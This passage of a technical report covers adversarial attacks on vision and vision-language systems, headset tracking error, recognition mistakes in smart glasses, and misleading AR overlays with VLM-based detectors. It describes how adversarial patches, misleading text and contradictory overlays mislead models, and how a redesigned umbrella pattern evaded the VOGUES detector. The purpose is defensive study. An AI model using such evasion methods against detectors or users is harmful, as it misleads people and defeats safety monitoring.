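minimise, over the weights, the average of [ the largest *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) for any allowed *δ* ]

If the developer uses ten steps to find each change, training takes roughly eleven times the usual computation. Accuracy on ordinary images also often falls somewhat. The protection is strongest against the kinds of change the developer included, so a model trained to ignore faint noise may still fail when someone wears a bright patch. Morgulis and colleagues report that one new attack broke all previously published defences, so success against existing attacks is weak evidence that a defence will last.

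A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee that no change to the image within a stated limit can alter the software's answer. One such defence against patches uses voting. Suppose the software cuts an image into 40 vertical strips and classifies each separately, and 27 strips vote for "stop sign" and 10 for the runner-up. If a patch of the permitted size can touch at most six strips, it can at worst change the result to 21 against 16, so "stop sign" still wins. The guarantee holds whatever pattern is on the patch, but it does not cover patches above the permitted size. The model also has to run 40 times per image, and each strip contains much less information than the whole picture. Existing certified methods mostly protect classifiers. Xie and colleagues knew of no certified defence or adversarial training method for the kind of tracker that drones use.

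Some defences against misleading text weaken the parts of the image encoder that respond to written words. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that such a change substantially improved accuracy in several VLMs without retraining. Iranmanesh and Liu judge that two earlier defences reduced errors caused by misleading text but did not eliminate them. Burbano and colleagues object to making devices ignore text altogether, because cars need to obey road workers who hold up signs. Deciding whether an instruction makes sense in the situation is harder than ignoring all text, though some instructions, such as a command to drive into an obstacle, clearly do not.

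Cross-checks look for contradictions between successive frames or between sensors. Xie and colleagues tested VOGUES, a defence that looks for inconsistencies in a tracker's results over time. On average, it raised an alarm in 88.8% of attacks with the patterned umbrella and 3.7% of ordinary tracking, but an ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time. When the researchers redesigned the pattern to look more consistent, the alarm rate fell to 52.4%, below the rate for the ordinary umbrella, and the attack lost less than ten percentage points of its effectiveness. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging ordinary umbrellas would therefore miss much of the redesigned attack.

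Comparing the camera with radar or lidar is a stronger check against hidden objects, because a pattern printed on a shirt does not remove the wearer's radar echo. The extra sensors cost money and can cause false alarms, and *Beyond Crash* (2026) cites recent studies in which they did not fully rule out attacks. Radar also cannot read a sign. A map could help with signs, but Wang and colleagues found that the manuals and websites of 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition mentioned only cameras. A car that ignored every sign missing from its map would resist most fakes, but it would also drive past a real temporary stop sign at roadworks.

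## How headsets track their own position, and what happens when tracking fails

An augmented-reality headset can identify a valve correctly and still display that valve's label on the one beside it. To keep a label attached to a real object, the headset must track its own pose (its position and orientation in the room) and redraw the label whenever the wearer moves. Headsets usually estimate their pose by visual-inertial tracking, which combines cameras with motion sensors. If the estimated pose is wrong, everything the headset draws appears in the wrong place.

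### From camera frames to a pose

The software first searches each camera frame for features, small patches that it can find again, such as the corner of a picture frame. A patch of bare wall is useless, and a patch on a straight edge is ambiguous because the edge looks the same all along its length. The software then matches features between frames and between cameras. It calculates a feature's distance from two views of it, using the same geometry as stereo depth, and adds the feature as a point in a three-dimensional map.

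Motion sensors cover the gaps between frames. The three headsets that de Mayo, Cremers and Pire (2025), in *The Monado SLAM Dataset for Egocentric Visual-Inertial Tracking*, used for their recordings take 1,000 motion readings a second but only 30 to 54 camera frames. A gyroscope measures how fast the head turns and an accelerometer measures its acceleration. If the headset moves at speed *v* and its acceleration is *a* after subtracting gravity, then after time *t*

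new position = old position + *vt* + ½*at*²

A constant error of 0.05 m/s² in the measured acceleration puts the position off by 0.03 millimetres after a thirtieth of a second, 2.5 centimetres after one second and 2.5 metres after ten. The prediction is very accurate between camera frames but soon becomes useless without the cameras.

To correct it, the software calculates where each map point should appear in the image if the predicted pose is right, and compares this with where the camera found it. It then adjusts the pose to minimise a sum of roughly this form:

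Σ (pixel error / expected pixel error)² + Σ (departure from inertial prediction / expected inertial error)²

A measurement with a large expected error counts for less, so a blurred feature should have little influence.

The software also builds a map by saving frames with a substantially new view as keyframes, along with the points they contain (Du, Hu and colleagues, *SHARE*, 2026). When the wearer returns to a mapped place, the software can recognise it and remove the error that has built up since, a step called loop closure. Using a map can greatly improve accuracy. *Project Aria* (2023), which describes Meta's research glasses, reports that their live tracking drifts by up to 0.4% of the distance travelled, or 2 metres after a 500-metre walk. After later processing with a map, the typical error within a room was at most 1.5 centimetres. When the correction is made live, however, a label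 that has drifted slowly may suddenly jump back.

### What breaks it

On a blank wall, the software finds few features, often bunched in one corner of the image, so many slightly different poses fit them equally well. Darkness has a similar effect because noise hides the features, and the camera may lengthen its exposure, which adds blur.

Fast head turns disrupt tracking at several steps. Suppose a tracking camera has 640 pixels across a 100-degree view and takes 30 frames a second. If the head turns at 200 degrees a second, features move about 43 pixels between frames, which makes them harder to match. Fast turns also blur the image, which removes the features that tracking needs and causes a distribution shift for recognition models.

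Moving people break the assumption that map points stay still. If someone walks to the right close to the cameras, the headset may calculate that the wearer is moving left, because that best fits the image. The motion sensors can only partly correct this error, because acceleration is zero both at rest and at a steady speed.

Better matching helps with some of these problems. ORB-SLAM3 is a widely used open-source tracker for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). *Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?* (2026) reports that replacing ORB-SLAM3's matching step with a neural network overcame failures from blur, poor light and large movements between frames. Weighting each match by the network's confidence also improved accuracy in poor conditions.

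### Absolute and relative error

To measure tracking error, researchers record the device's true path with an external system and line up the estimated path with it. With *N* estimated positions *p̂*ᵢ and true positions *p*ᵢ, the absolute pose error is

absolute error = √[ (1/*N*) Σ ‖*p̂*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ‖² ]

For relative pose error, they cut the path into *M* short pieces and compare the estimated movement Δ*p̂*ⱼ in each piece with the true movement Δ*p*ⱼ, both measured from the pose at the start of the piece:

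relative error = √[ (1/*M*) Σ ‖Δ*p̂*ⱼ − Δ*p*ⱼ‖² ]

Absolute error mainly reflects drift, while relative error mainly reflects jitter. If a headset's relative error is only 1 millimetre for every 10 centimetres it moves, but always in the same direction, its labels will be 10 centimetres off after 10 metres.

Both formulas measure position only, and a small error in orientation can matter more. If the orientation is wrong by an angle *θ*, a label at distance *D* moves by

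displacement = *D* tan *θ*

If the headset's estimate of its orientation is off by one degree, a label 3 metres away shifts by about 5 centimetres (3 × 0.0175, the angle in radians), enough to move it from one switch to the next. At half a metre, the same error shifts the label by under 1 centimetre. A sideways position error of 5 centimetres shifts the label by 5 centimetres at any distance.

### Five devices on one helmet

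Manufacturers do not publish their tracking errors, so independent measurements are useful. In *XR Reality Check*, Hu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial devices at Duke University. They mounted two 3D-printed heads on a helmet so one person could wear one device and carry two others through the same movements. A 28-camera motion-capture system tracked infrared markers on each device with an average position error below 0.4 millimetres.

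The 16 scenarios combined four movements, two speeds and two versions of a room. The wearer turned their head, stepped from side to side, walked in a semicircle around a target, or walked back and forth with abrupt U-turns. Projectors covered the walls with a brick pattern in the feature-rich version, and the walls were blank in the featureless one. The team measured relative error over 10-centimetre segments of the path.

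| Device | Tracking cameras | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Vision Pro | 6 | 0.52 cm | 3.62 cm |
| Meta Quest 3 | 4 | 0.77 cm | 4.52 cm |
| Magic Leap 2 | 3 | 0.93 cm | 6.11 cm |
| XReal Air 2 Ultra glasses | 2 | 1.29 cm | 8.44 cm |
| HoloLens 2 | 4 | 1.43 cm | 9.11 cm |
| ORB-SLAM3 with a separate camera | 2 | 1.57 cm | 6.71 cm |

The HoloLens 2's relative error was about 2.8 times the Vision Pro's. In individual scenarios, errors ranged from under a centimetre to over 10 centimetres. When the wearer circled the target quickly, blank walls raised the XReal's absolute error by 101%, from 9.06 to 18.19 centimetres, and the Vision Pro's by 3%, from 4.98 to 5.15 centimetres. Faster side steps in the feature-rich room also raised the HoloLens 2's absolute error from 9.80 to 16.06 centimetres.

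More cameras cover more of the room, which probably explains much of the Vision Pro's advantage over the XReal. The number of cameras doesn't explain why the HoloLens 2, which has four, came last among the commercial devices. Its estimated path had the right shape but lagged behind the true one, which Hu and colleagues attribute to its older processor. The test included only five devices, and they differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

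The comparison also slightly favoured the Vision Pro, because the person always wore it while the other devices sat higher up on the printed heads, where they may have moved differently. The rig added up to 3.1 kilograms, so the movements were not entirely natural. But the differences between the devices are large, and all of them had trouble meeting the demands of augmented reality. Hu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people tolerated about 15.6 millimetres of drift in virtual reality but only 3.2 millimetres when virtual objects appeared against the real world. Every device's mean relative error was between those two figures.

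### Using a headset as the measuring instrument

Motion capture needs a specially equipped room, so the Duke team also tested whether a Vision Pro could replace it. They fixed the XReal glasses rigidly to a Vision Pro and measured the glasses' error against both the Vision Pro and motion capture. The two sets of measurements agreed well for relative error, with an R² of 0.830 (1 would be perfect), but poorly for absolute error, with an R² of 0.387.

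Hu and colleagues hypothesize that the difference arises because the two devices pass the same blank walls and make the same turns, and so drift together. If the XReal has drifted 9 centimetres to the left and the Vision Pro 4 centimetres to the left, the comparison shows an error of only 5 centimetres. Relative error starts afresh every 10 centimetres, so shared drift has little room to build up. The size of the Vision Pro's own errors does not explain the difference, because in the main experiments its mean error was about 40% of the XReal's on both measures. The Vision Pro did tend to underestimate absolute error when the wearer walked around, as the shared-drift hypothesis predicts. The team ran this test only at the slower speed in the feature-rich room, so it does not show how well the substitute works in harder conditions.

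### Games, flickering lights and passers-by

People playing games move much more violently than the Duke volunteers did. The Monado dataset has 64 recordings from three virtual-reality headsets, over five hours in total, including sessions of boxing and rhythm games. De Mayo and colleagues ran five open-source trackers on these recordings, and at each moment a tracker could use only the images available so far. More than half of all runs had an absolute error above 10 centimetres, and some trackers crashed or lost the path completely.

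All five trackers failed on recordings with sudden head movements, which exceeded the range of the motion sensors, and on recordings where a person moved close to the cameras. Flickering lights caused ORB-SLAM3 to make an abrupt correction. The two trackers that were best overall gave the worst estimates when the wearer sat in front of screens with moving content, so a tracker's average score does not reliably predict its performance in a particular setting.

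Some published errors are also lower than a headset would achieve in live use. Three of the trackers reached median errors of 2.2 to 2.5 centimetres when they could use later images to revise earlier positions, but a headset has to draw its label immediately, before those later images exist.

These are research systems, and the headsets' own software may do better. *Benchmarking Egocentric Visual-Inertial SLAM at City Scale* (2025) found that the Aria glasses' own tracking far outperformed an academic system on long walks through a city. The dataset shows which conditions are hard, but not how often a commercial headset fails in them.

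### Misplaced arrows, markers and organs

Drift matters most in navigation, because users walk a long way and may never return to a mapped place. In a test of phone-based augmented reality, *Robust Localization with Visual-Inertial Odometry Constraints for Markerless Mobile AR* (2023) found that with local tracking alone, the position error grew as the phone moved and levelled off above two metres. An error that large could easily make an arrow point to the wrong door. Periodically matching the camera image against a prepared map kept the error much lower.

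In industrial work the distances are shorter, but delay can misplace content even when the estimated path is accurate. If the head turns at 100 degrees a second, a pose 20 milliseconds old is off by 2 degrees, which shifts a label 3 metres away by 10 centimetres. Du and colleagues studied people who use a headset to place a marker where a robot should clean. If the marker lags, they can be unsure where the robot will go. The system gives the headset priority over the robot when both share a map. It cut the average tracking delay by 43%, to 13 milliseconds. In a separate test of single-camera tracking for work with robots, *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports a typical error of 4.4 centimetres, with peaks near 13 centimetres at start-up and at an abrupt change of direction.

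Tracking can be much steadier in a small, controlled space. *Hot Wire 5D+* (2026) had people follow virtual paths with a Magic Leap 2. External cameras showed no progressive drift during the trials, but the paths had small fixed offsets from the start. These offsets didn't matter in the study because participants followed whatever they saw, but on a real workpiece the tool would be off by the same amount.

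Surgeons need accuracy in millimetres. Xiang, Heiselman and Miga (2025), in *Comprehensive mixed reality surgical navigation system for liver surgery*, anchored a virtual cube above a table, disturbed the headset in four ways and measured how far the cube had moved. They tested a HoloLens 2 alone and then with a reflective reference marker fixed in the scene. Xiang and Miga (2026), in *Self-contained intraoperative surface acquisition on a mixed-reality headset*, repeated the test on a Magic Leap 2 without the marker. Each figure comes from 40 trials:

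| Disturbance | HoloLens 2 (mean) | HoloLens 2 with marker (mean) | Magic Leap 2 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking 7 m away and back | 3.7 mm | 1.0 mm | 0.8 mm |
| Sudden head movement | 5.1 mm | 0.9 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Covering the sensors | 4.5 mm | 1.1 mm | 1.3 mm |
| Placing an object in the cube's space | 2.8 mm | 1.3 mm | 1.2 mm |

These errors are far smaller than Duke's, largely because the operator measured the cube after returning to it, when the headset could recognise the place again. They still matter when targets are small. In *Optical See-Through and Video See-Through Head-Mounted Displays for Percutaneous Biopsies* (Jacob, Böhner and colleagues, 2026), one target in a biopsy test was 5 millimetres across, so a 4-millimetre shift would put the centre of its image outside the target. Tissue deformation also causes errors. When Xiang and colleagues deformed a model liver as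 surgery would, virtual targets were off by 7.4 millimetres on average even with the marker, and correcting for the deformation reduced this to 3.0 millimetres.

Another result from Jacob and colleagues seems to contradict Duke's ranking. Five people traced the outline of a virtual shape on paper from several angles. Their tracings differed by an average of 36.7 millimetres with the Vision Pro and 7.4 with the Magic Leap 2. But tracing adds errors from the display and from the person's depth perception, and the Vision Pro shows the room through video while the Magic Leap 2 has transparent lenses. A headset with a smaller pose error can therefore still show content that people place less accurately. In the biopsies, neither headset was consistently better.

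All of these surgical tests used models, so they do not show how often drift affects patients. Clinical evidence is limited. *Augmented Reality in Navigated Surgery*, a systematic review, found many reports of errors below 3 millimetres but rated most of the evidence as very low certainty. More than 65% of its studies used HoloLens devices, mostly with markers. *Augmented Reality Navigation in Craniomaxillofacial/Head and Neck Surgery*, which reports on a series of operations, lists drifting virtual objects and overhead lighting among the technology's limitations.

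### Estimating the error while the device runs

When a headset is in use, no motion-capture system measures its tracking error, so the headset has to estimate the error from its own data. The usual method calculates a region of uncertainty around the estimated pose, but *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026) points out that the true pose is not guaranteed to lie inside that region. The paper's alternative guarantees that it does, as long as measurement errors stay within assumed limits.

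Other researchers train a model to recognise the signs of poor tracking. *SiTAR* (Scargill, Chen and colleagues, 2023) estimated where in a room a device's tracking error was high and displayed warning signs there. *SEESys* (Hu, Scargill and colleagues, 2024) made such estimates while the device was running, with a typical error of 0.235 centimetres and a delay of 37 milliseconds. Audio warnings based on these estimates reduced tracking error by 25%, presumably because people moved more carefully. The estimator in SHARE uses the camera image, the positions of the matched features in it, and eight numbers, including brightness and the count of matches.

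Darkness can also corrupt the signals that a device uses to detect a tracking failure. In *Confidently Lost*, Rajule, Neelamagam and Bera (2026) tested MASt3R-SLAM, a tracker whose neural network predicts the shape of the scene from pairs of images. The tracker accepts a match when the predictions for the two images agree to within 10 centimetres. In one dark recording, it processed 1,605 frames at normal speed and reported no error, but kept only seven keyframes. Over 95% of the matches it accepted in the dark were wrong. Without visible structure in the images, the network predicted much the same shape for both, and even two frames of pure noise gave 94% agreement.

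The tracker adds a keyframe only when the share of good matches falls, so this false agreement also stopped the map from growing. Rajule and colleagues therefore propose treating unusually high agreement between keyframes as an alarm, which takes no extra computation. At a threshold of 65%, it caught 9 of 11 failed runs and raised no false alarms on 55 working ones, but they chose the threshold using those same runs. On a robot that was tracking normally, agreement reached 72%, which would have set off the alarm. Each camera would need its own threshold, and nobody has yet tried the method on a headset. The alarm can also come late, because it needs at least two keyframes. In three of the failed runs, the first reading came 5.6 to 10.5 seconds after the start, enough time for a person to walk 8 to 15 metres at a normal pace.

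## Recognition errors and misleading overlays in smart glasses and headsets

A headset can track its position perfectly and still give its wearer a wrong answer about the object in front of them. Smart glasses increasingly use a vision-language model (VLM) to answer spoken questions, and its wrong answers sound just like its correct ones. Devices with a display can also mislead by drawing virtual content that covers a real sign or changes its apparent meaning.

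### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

People use current smart glasses to identify objects, translate text, find their way and get recommendations, and some glasses can match faces to contact details. Yuan and colleagues compare 12 products released between September 2023 and June 2026. Eleven list a cloud AI service such as Meta AI or Qwen. Six have no display, so the wearer can only listen to the answer.

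Schenck (2026) tried Google's new glasses at a promotional event in November and reports in *Google's Intelligent Eyewear is great at translation* that they translated signs, product labels and speech well. The speech translation came slightly late, though, so Schenck ended up nodding at what the other person had said a sentence earlier.

*Egocentric Co-Pilot* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with a fairly typical sequence of steps. Software on the glasses detects that the wearer is speaking and keeps a little of the preceding sound so that it does not lose the first word. It crops and shrinks the video, then streams the sound and video to a server. There, speech recognition turns the question into text, a model processes the text together with the images, and speech software reads out the reply. The model can also call on other programs. For a board game, one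 program locates the pieces, a game engine chooses a move, and the language model explains it. The system accepts a board position only after getting the same result from enough frames.

Many questions need facts that are not in the image, such as the price of a sofa online. The system then has to identify the object and look it up, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, measured how well image and text searches work. Its image database covered 93% of the objects in the questions, but a search with the whole photograph found the right object only 52% of the time. Cropping the photograph by hand raised this to 58%. Text searches of the web returned pages with the necessary facts for about 89% of questions. Identifying the object therefore seems harder than finding facts about it.

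### The wrong moment and the wrong "this"

A spoken question takes a second or two, and the wearer's head may move in that time, so a single camera frame may miss what the question is about. Suppose someone asks when the next train leaves while glancing at a departure board, and is looking in their bag for a ticket by the time they finish. A frame from the end of the question would show the bag, and one from the start may show the floor if they began speaking before they looked up. Sending several frames makes it more likely that one shows the board, but it takes longer, and the model must then identify the relevant frame.

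An answer can also be correct for the frame it was based on but out of date by the time the wearer hears it, for example if a pedestrian light has changed. Glasses that keep a record of past observations can also store errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that a wearer can retry after a wrong answer, whereas a false memory may affect them long after the original observation. If the glasses mistook a colleague's keys for the wearer's, the wearer could get a wrong answer days later when asking "where did I leave my keys?"

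Another problem is that the word "this" can be ambiguous. In a shop, "how much sugar is in this?" could refer to any of dozens of packets. According to Schenck, Google's glasses use context, so the wearer can indicate an object by picking it up or pointing at it. The system by Yang and colleagues traces a line from the pointing hand into a three-dimensional model of the scene. If the meaning is still unclear, the system can ask a short question, such as whether the wearer means the piece on the left or the one near the corner.

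Asking every time would be tiresome, so the system weighs the value of an answer against the cost of another question. In a simplified version of this trade-off, let *p* be the probability that the best guess is right, *W* the cost of answering about the wrong object and *Q* the cost of asking. Asking is better when

(1 − *p*)*W* > *Q*

If a wrong answer wastes 60 seconds and asking the user a question takes 5 seconds, the system should ask whenever the probability that its answer is right, *p*, is below about 92%. When the object is a medicine, a wrong answer could do so much harm that the system should nearly always ask. This rule requires a calibrated estimate of *p*, which vision-language models usually do not provide.

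### Invented details and false premises

A wearer may also ask about something that is not there. If the wearer asks "Why did I leave my hat?" when there was no hat, a model that misses the error will make up a reason. *EGOILLUSION* (Seth, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around such questions. It has 8,000 questions and 1,400 first-person videos, which last from 30 seconds to more than five minutes and show activities such as cooking and assembling furniture.

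Annotators wrote the misleading questions in three main ways. Some questions mention an object that never appears in the video. Others replace the object the person handles with one lying nearby. This swap is harder to detect because both objects are in the scene. The rest change the order of events.

People answered 86.1% of the questions correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.4% and GPT-4o 58.8%, which is poor for a test where many questions are yes-or-no. Both scored about 54% on questions about things absent from the video. Model size made little difference, since a model with half a billion parameters scored 58.1%, the same as a version with 7 billion.

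When Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model, MiniCPM, answered yes-or-no questions wrongly, they said yes much more often than no. For many everyday questions, a wrong yes is more dangerous. If someone asks "did I turn off the stove?", a wrong no is safer because they will go and check.

Seth and colleagues designed the questions to cause mistakes, and the models they tested are long out of date, so these scores do not mean that glasses give wrong answers 40% of the time. In a manual review of wrong answers, perception errors made up 48.6% of Gemini's mistakes, and much of the rest came from faulty reasoning about things the model had identified correctly.

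### When declining is better than guessing

A good assistant should decline to answer if the image is too dark or blurred. Wang and colleagues therefore give one point for a correct answer, zero for declining and minus one for a wrong answer. Their benchmark has about 6,500 single questions and 2,000 longer conversations. Of its 7,943 images, 79% show a first-person view, mostly from Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The collectors deliberately took about 15% of these in poor conditions: in low light, blurred, rotated, cut off at the edge or partly hidden.

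A penalty of one point may be too small. If someone acts on a wrong answer about an allergy, the harm is far greater than the benefit of a right one. The last three columns of this table show how each system's score changes when a wrong answer costs one, two or three points:

| System, single questions | Right | Declined | Wrong | Wrong costs 1 | Wrong costs 2 | Wrong costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
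| GPT-5 with its own search | 62.7% | 6.8% | 30.5% | 32.2 | 1.7 | −28.8 |
| Gemini with its own search | 58.2% | 3.1% | 38.7% | 19.5 | −19.2 | −57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet with its own search | 45.7% | 5.8% | 48.5% | −2.8 | −51.3 | −99.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini with basic search | 48.7% | 34.1% | 17.2% | 31.5 | 14.3 | −2.9 |
| Winner of a public competition | 29.3% | 61.2% | 9.6% | 19.7 | 10.1 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 scores highest when the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, but GPT-5 Mini, which was told to say "I don't know" when unsure, does better when the penalty is two. At three points, only the competition winner still scores above zero. The comparison with the winner is approximate because its questions came from a separate test set. Declining some questions does not make the remaining answers reliable. The winner declined most questions, but a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong, as were about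 a third of GPT-5's.

The large commercial systems performed considerably worse on poor images. The best score with a one-point penalty was 20 for low-light images and 24 for partly hidden objects. Systems did much better when text on the object helped to identify it than when they had to rely on its appearance alone. In longer conversations, the best system successfully completed an average of 3.2 out of 4.9 turns.

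The benchmark tests the whole assistant, so its results overstate how often recognition alone fails. Only 462 of the single questions ask for something directly visible, such as the brand on a milk carton. A wrong price may come from an outdated web page even if the system identified the product correctly. The models in the benchmark date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But GlassGround tested models from 2026, and their large losses on real camera images suggest that poor images are still a serious problem.

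### Guessing what the wearer wants

Some developers hope that glasses will offer help before the wearer has fully asked for it. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces WAGIBench, a benchmark for testing this. It contains 3,477 recordings, totalling 29 hours, of 348 people acting out 165 scripts while wearing Aria research glasses. In one script, a person puts an item in a recycling bin and then looks at a second item, with the goal of finding out whether it is recyclable.

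Models also received a transcript of the speech, simulated information from apps such as a calendar, and descriptions of earlier recordings. On a subset that needed only sight and sound, people chose the right goal from four similar options 93% of the time, compared with 84% for the best model. When the wrong options were less similar, people were right 97% of the time and the best model 91%.

GPT-4.1 chose correctly from a list of options about 88% of the time on the full set, but its average relevance score was only 0.55 when it had to propose a goal itself, as it would on a device in use. Veerabadran and colleagues describe this as producing relevant goals 55% of the time, but their automated judge gave one point for a very relevant goal and half a point for a borderline one. An average of 0.55 could mean that 55% of the suggestions were very relevant and the rest useless, or that 10%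 were very relevant and 90% borderline, in which case the suggestions would mostly be annoying rather than wrong.

Errors on this benchmark can come from speech recognition as well as vision. In one recording, a man says that he is looking for his keys, but the speech software returned an empty transcript and the model proposed the wrong goal. Every recording contains a moment when someone wants help, so the benchmark does not test whether glasses would interrupt at the wrong time.

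### What blind users gain, and what errors cost them

Blind and low-vision people may have the most to gain from these assistants, but they also have a harder time checking the answers. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), participants kept a diary of 551 uses of an app built on GPT-4o. The app was highly accurate at describing scenes, and its ratings for trust and satisfaction were higher than those of an older captioning model in an earlier study.

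Participants asked follow-up questions in 68% of the entries, and the app was less reliable when answering them. Of its follow-up answers about text and graphics, 34.6% contained at least one false detail, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time or confusion between 100 mg and 200 mg of a medicine. A blind person can't check a dose by glancing at the box and may have no reason to doubt a fluent, plausible answer, so high trust in the app is not clearly a good sign in this study.

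Blind users also have to work harder to find out that an answer is wrong. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes this problem in computer support. If an AI tool refers to a button that does not exist, a sighted person quickly sees that it is missing, but a blind person may have to go through the whole interface with a screen reader to be sure.

In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind participants used product instructions that an AI model had rewritten. They searched for an AM/PM slider that did not exist and listened for a click that never came. They usually noticed when the instructions moved to a different step, and recovered by asking again. False details about the order of steps or the feel of a part were worse, and often stopped them until they had corrected several steps. These errors came from rewritten instructions, not misread camera images, but a false detail from smart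 glasses would be just as hard to disprove by touch.

Participants in *Sighted by Default* (2025) wanted assistants to admit uncertainty. One complained that the AI fills in unclear parts from the internet and "doesn't even tell me it can't see clearly". Of seven participants who had used AI assistants, three said delay was a main obstacle because answers came too late to use in changing situations. Most of the 15 participants welcomed a hands-free device, but they cared more about answer quality than about whether the camera was on their face or in their hand.

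Taking a new photograph from another angle is a better check than asking the same question twice, especially if glare or a fold in the packaging caused the error. For a medicine, asking a person or scanning the barcode is still safest.

There is some evidence that these tools help people in practice. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, covers tools that help blind people read forms, collect parcels from public lockers and get descriptions of their surroundings. In one study, four blind participants completed three paper forms after practice. This shows that the task is possible, but the sample is too small to show how often such a tool fails. For wearers in general, Yang and colleagues report that people completed more tasks with their assistant than with leading commercial ones, and were more satisfied. Neither result shows how many errors people encounter, or overlook,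 over months of ordinary use.

### Virtual content that changes the real scene

Unlike a wrong spoken answer, an overlay can change what the wearer sees of the scene. This can happen by accident, as when a menu covers a warning sign or tracking drift moves a correct label to the wrong switch. An attacker could also do it through an app.

How an overlay can mislead a user depends partly on the type of display. A headset like the Quest 3 shows the room as video, so its software can replace any part of the picture. Most glasses with transparent lenses can add light but not block it, so it is harder for them to hide a real sign, though they can still show a false arrow beside it.

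*Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) sorts these attacks by purpose. An attack can replace information. For example, a mirrored "3" placed over the number on an exit sign turns "Exit 3" into "Exit 8", and "traces of nuts" on a food label can become "traces of milk". An attack can also hide information, such as by covering the number on a speed limit sign with a white disc, or add false information, such as an arrow that points left when the emergency room is on the right.

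Their dataset, AR-VIM, has 452 pairs of videos from 202 scenes, and each pair shows a scene with and without virtual content. The virtual content is an attack in 241 pairs and harmless in the other 211. About two thirds of the pairs show pictures on a monitor, filmed with a phone, and the rest show real places through a Quest 3.

To detect the attacks, Xiu and Gorlatova gave GPT-4o both versions of a scene, along with any text that separate software had read from them. GPT-4o was right for 88.9% of the pairs and took about seven seconds to answer. Leaving out the extracted text lowered accuracy only to 87.0%. When they also replaced the step-by-step instructions with a single short question, accuracy fell to 62.8%, though the answer took half the time.

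Changing the wording of the instructions also shifted the balance between misses and false alarms, much as changing a detector's threshold does. Under the standard instructions, which described users as not easily fooled, GPT-4o missed 26 attacks and raised 24 false alarms. When the instructions described users as easily fooled, it missed 13 attacks but raised 125 false alarms, flagging well over half of the harmless scenes.

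Even the standard version flagged 11% of the harmless overlays, so nearly all of its alarms will be false if attacks are rare in ordinary use.

Comparing two versions of a scene also requires the view without any overlay, which an ordinary app may not be able to get. A detector that has only the combined view must first work out what is virtual. In *Advancing the Understanding and Evaluation of AR-Generated Scenes*, Duan, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) simply asked three models to explain what was happening in augmented images. GPT-4o mentioned virtual content in 71.4% of images where it was obvious, but in only 11.4% where it had realistic shadows, size and position. Asking directly about virtual content helped all three models a great deal, but realistic content remained the hardest to spot.

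*A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Andreyev and colleagues, 2025) instead follows the scene over time. A VLM lists the objects in each frame and the relations between them, and statistical software looks for suspicious changes. If an important object such as an exit sign is missing for two frames in a row, the system reports that something has removed it. This method reached 80.1% on an extended version of AR-VIM, against 69.4% for the next best method. Like other checks that compare frames over time, though, it cannot detect the loss of an object that was never visible, such as an exit sign that the overlay covered from the start.

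### Contradictory instructions in the same view

An attacker may not need to alter the real scene if another app is already giving the wearer directions. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies virtual elements that contradict each other, such as an arrow pointing left beside the text "Restroom is on the right".

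They assume that the headset, its sensors and its operating system all work properly. The attacker controls an ordinary app, which can draw anything anywhere but cannot alter another app's content or read its private data. The detector is also an ordinary app, which can examine the combined picture but cannot tell which app drew what. The attack succeeds if the contradictory content appears and the detector does not catch it within a reasonable time.

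Their dataset, ContrAR, contains 312 Quest 3 videos of 5 to 15 seconds, exactly half of them contradictory. They cover indoor and outdoor navigation, safety inspection, a smart apartment and a shop. The researchers tested 11 VLMs with either one frame or three frames from each video. These are the results for seven of them and for a version of GPT-4o that received only the text in the image:

| Model | Accuracy, one frame | Accuracy, three frames | Delay, one frame | Delay, three frames |
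|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.1% | 85.6% | 19.3 s | 23.8 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 86.5% | 11.5 s | 16.6 s |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 84.6% | 5.9 s | 7.3 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 76.6% | 14.3 s | 15.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 68.6% | 16.6 s | 18.0 s |
| Grok-4 | 68.3% | 64.7% | 27.8 s | 49.1 s |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 58.0% | 59.0% | 4.1 s | 4.3 s |
| GPT-4o, text only | 56.4% | 54.8% | 4.6 s | 6.3 s |

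The small Qwen model and the text-only version were barely useful, since guessing would score 50%. Extra frames made some models more accurate and others less so. GPT-5 was the most accurate but took 19 seconds, in which a person walking at a normal pace covers about 27 metres, far enough to follow a false arrow down the wrong corridor. GPT-4o was quicker, but still too slow to stop someone taking a wrong turn just ahead. These tests also used a fast connection of about 500 megabits per second.

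GPT-5's errors had several causes. In one video, it did not recognise a sun icon as virtual, so it missed the contradiction between the icon and the text. In another, an arrow led to a lift that was out of order, and the model wrongly interpreted the arrow as showing a different route. It also reported a contradiction between an advertisement and a notice that the offer had expired, although both could be true.

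The scoring may also have introduced errors. The models gave a final yes or no on whether the content could cause misunderstanding, distraction or harm, but the correct labels recorded only whether it was contradictory. A model that spotted a contradiction but judged it harmless could therefore be marked wrong.

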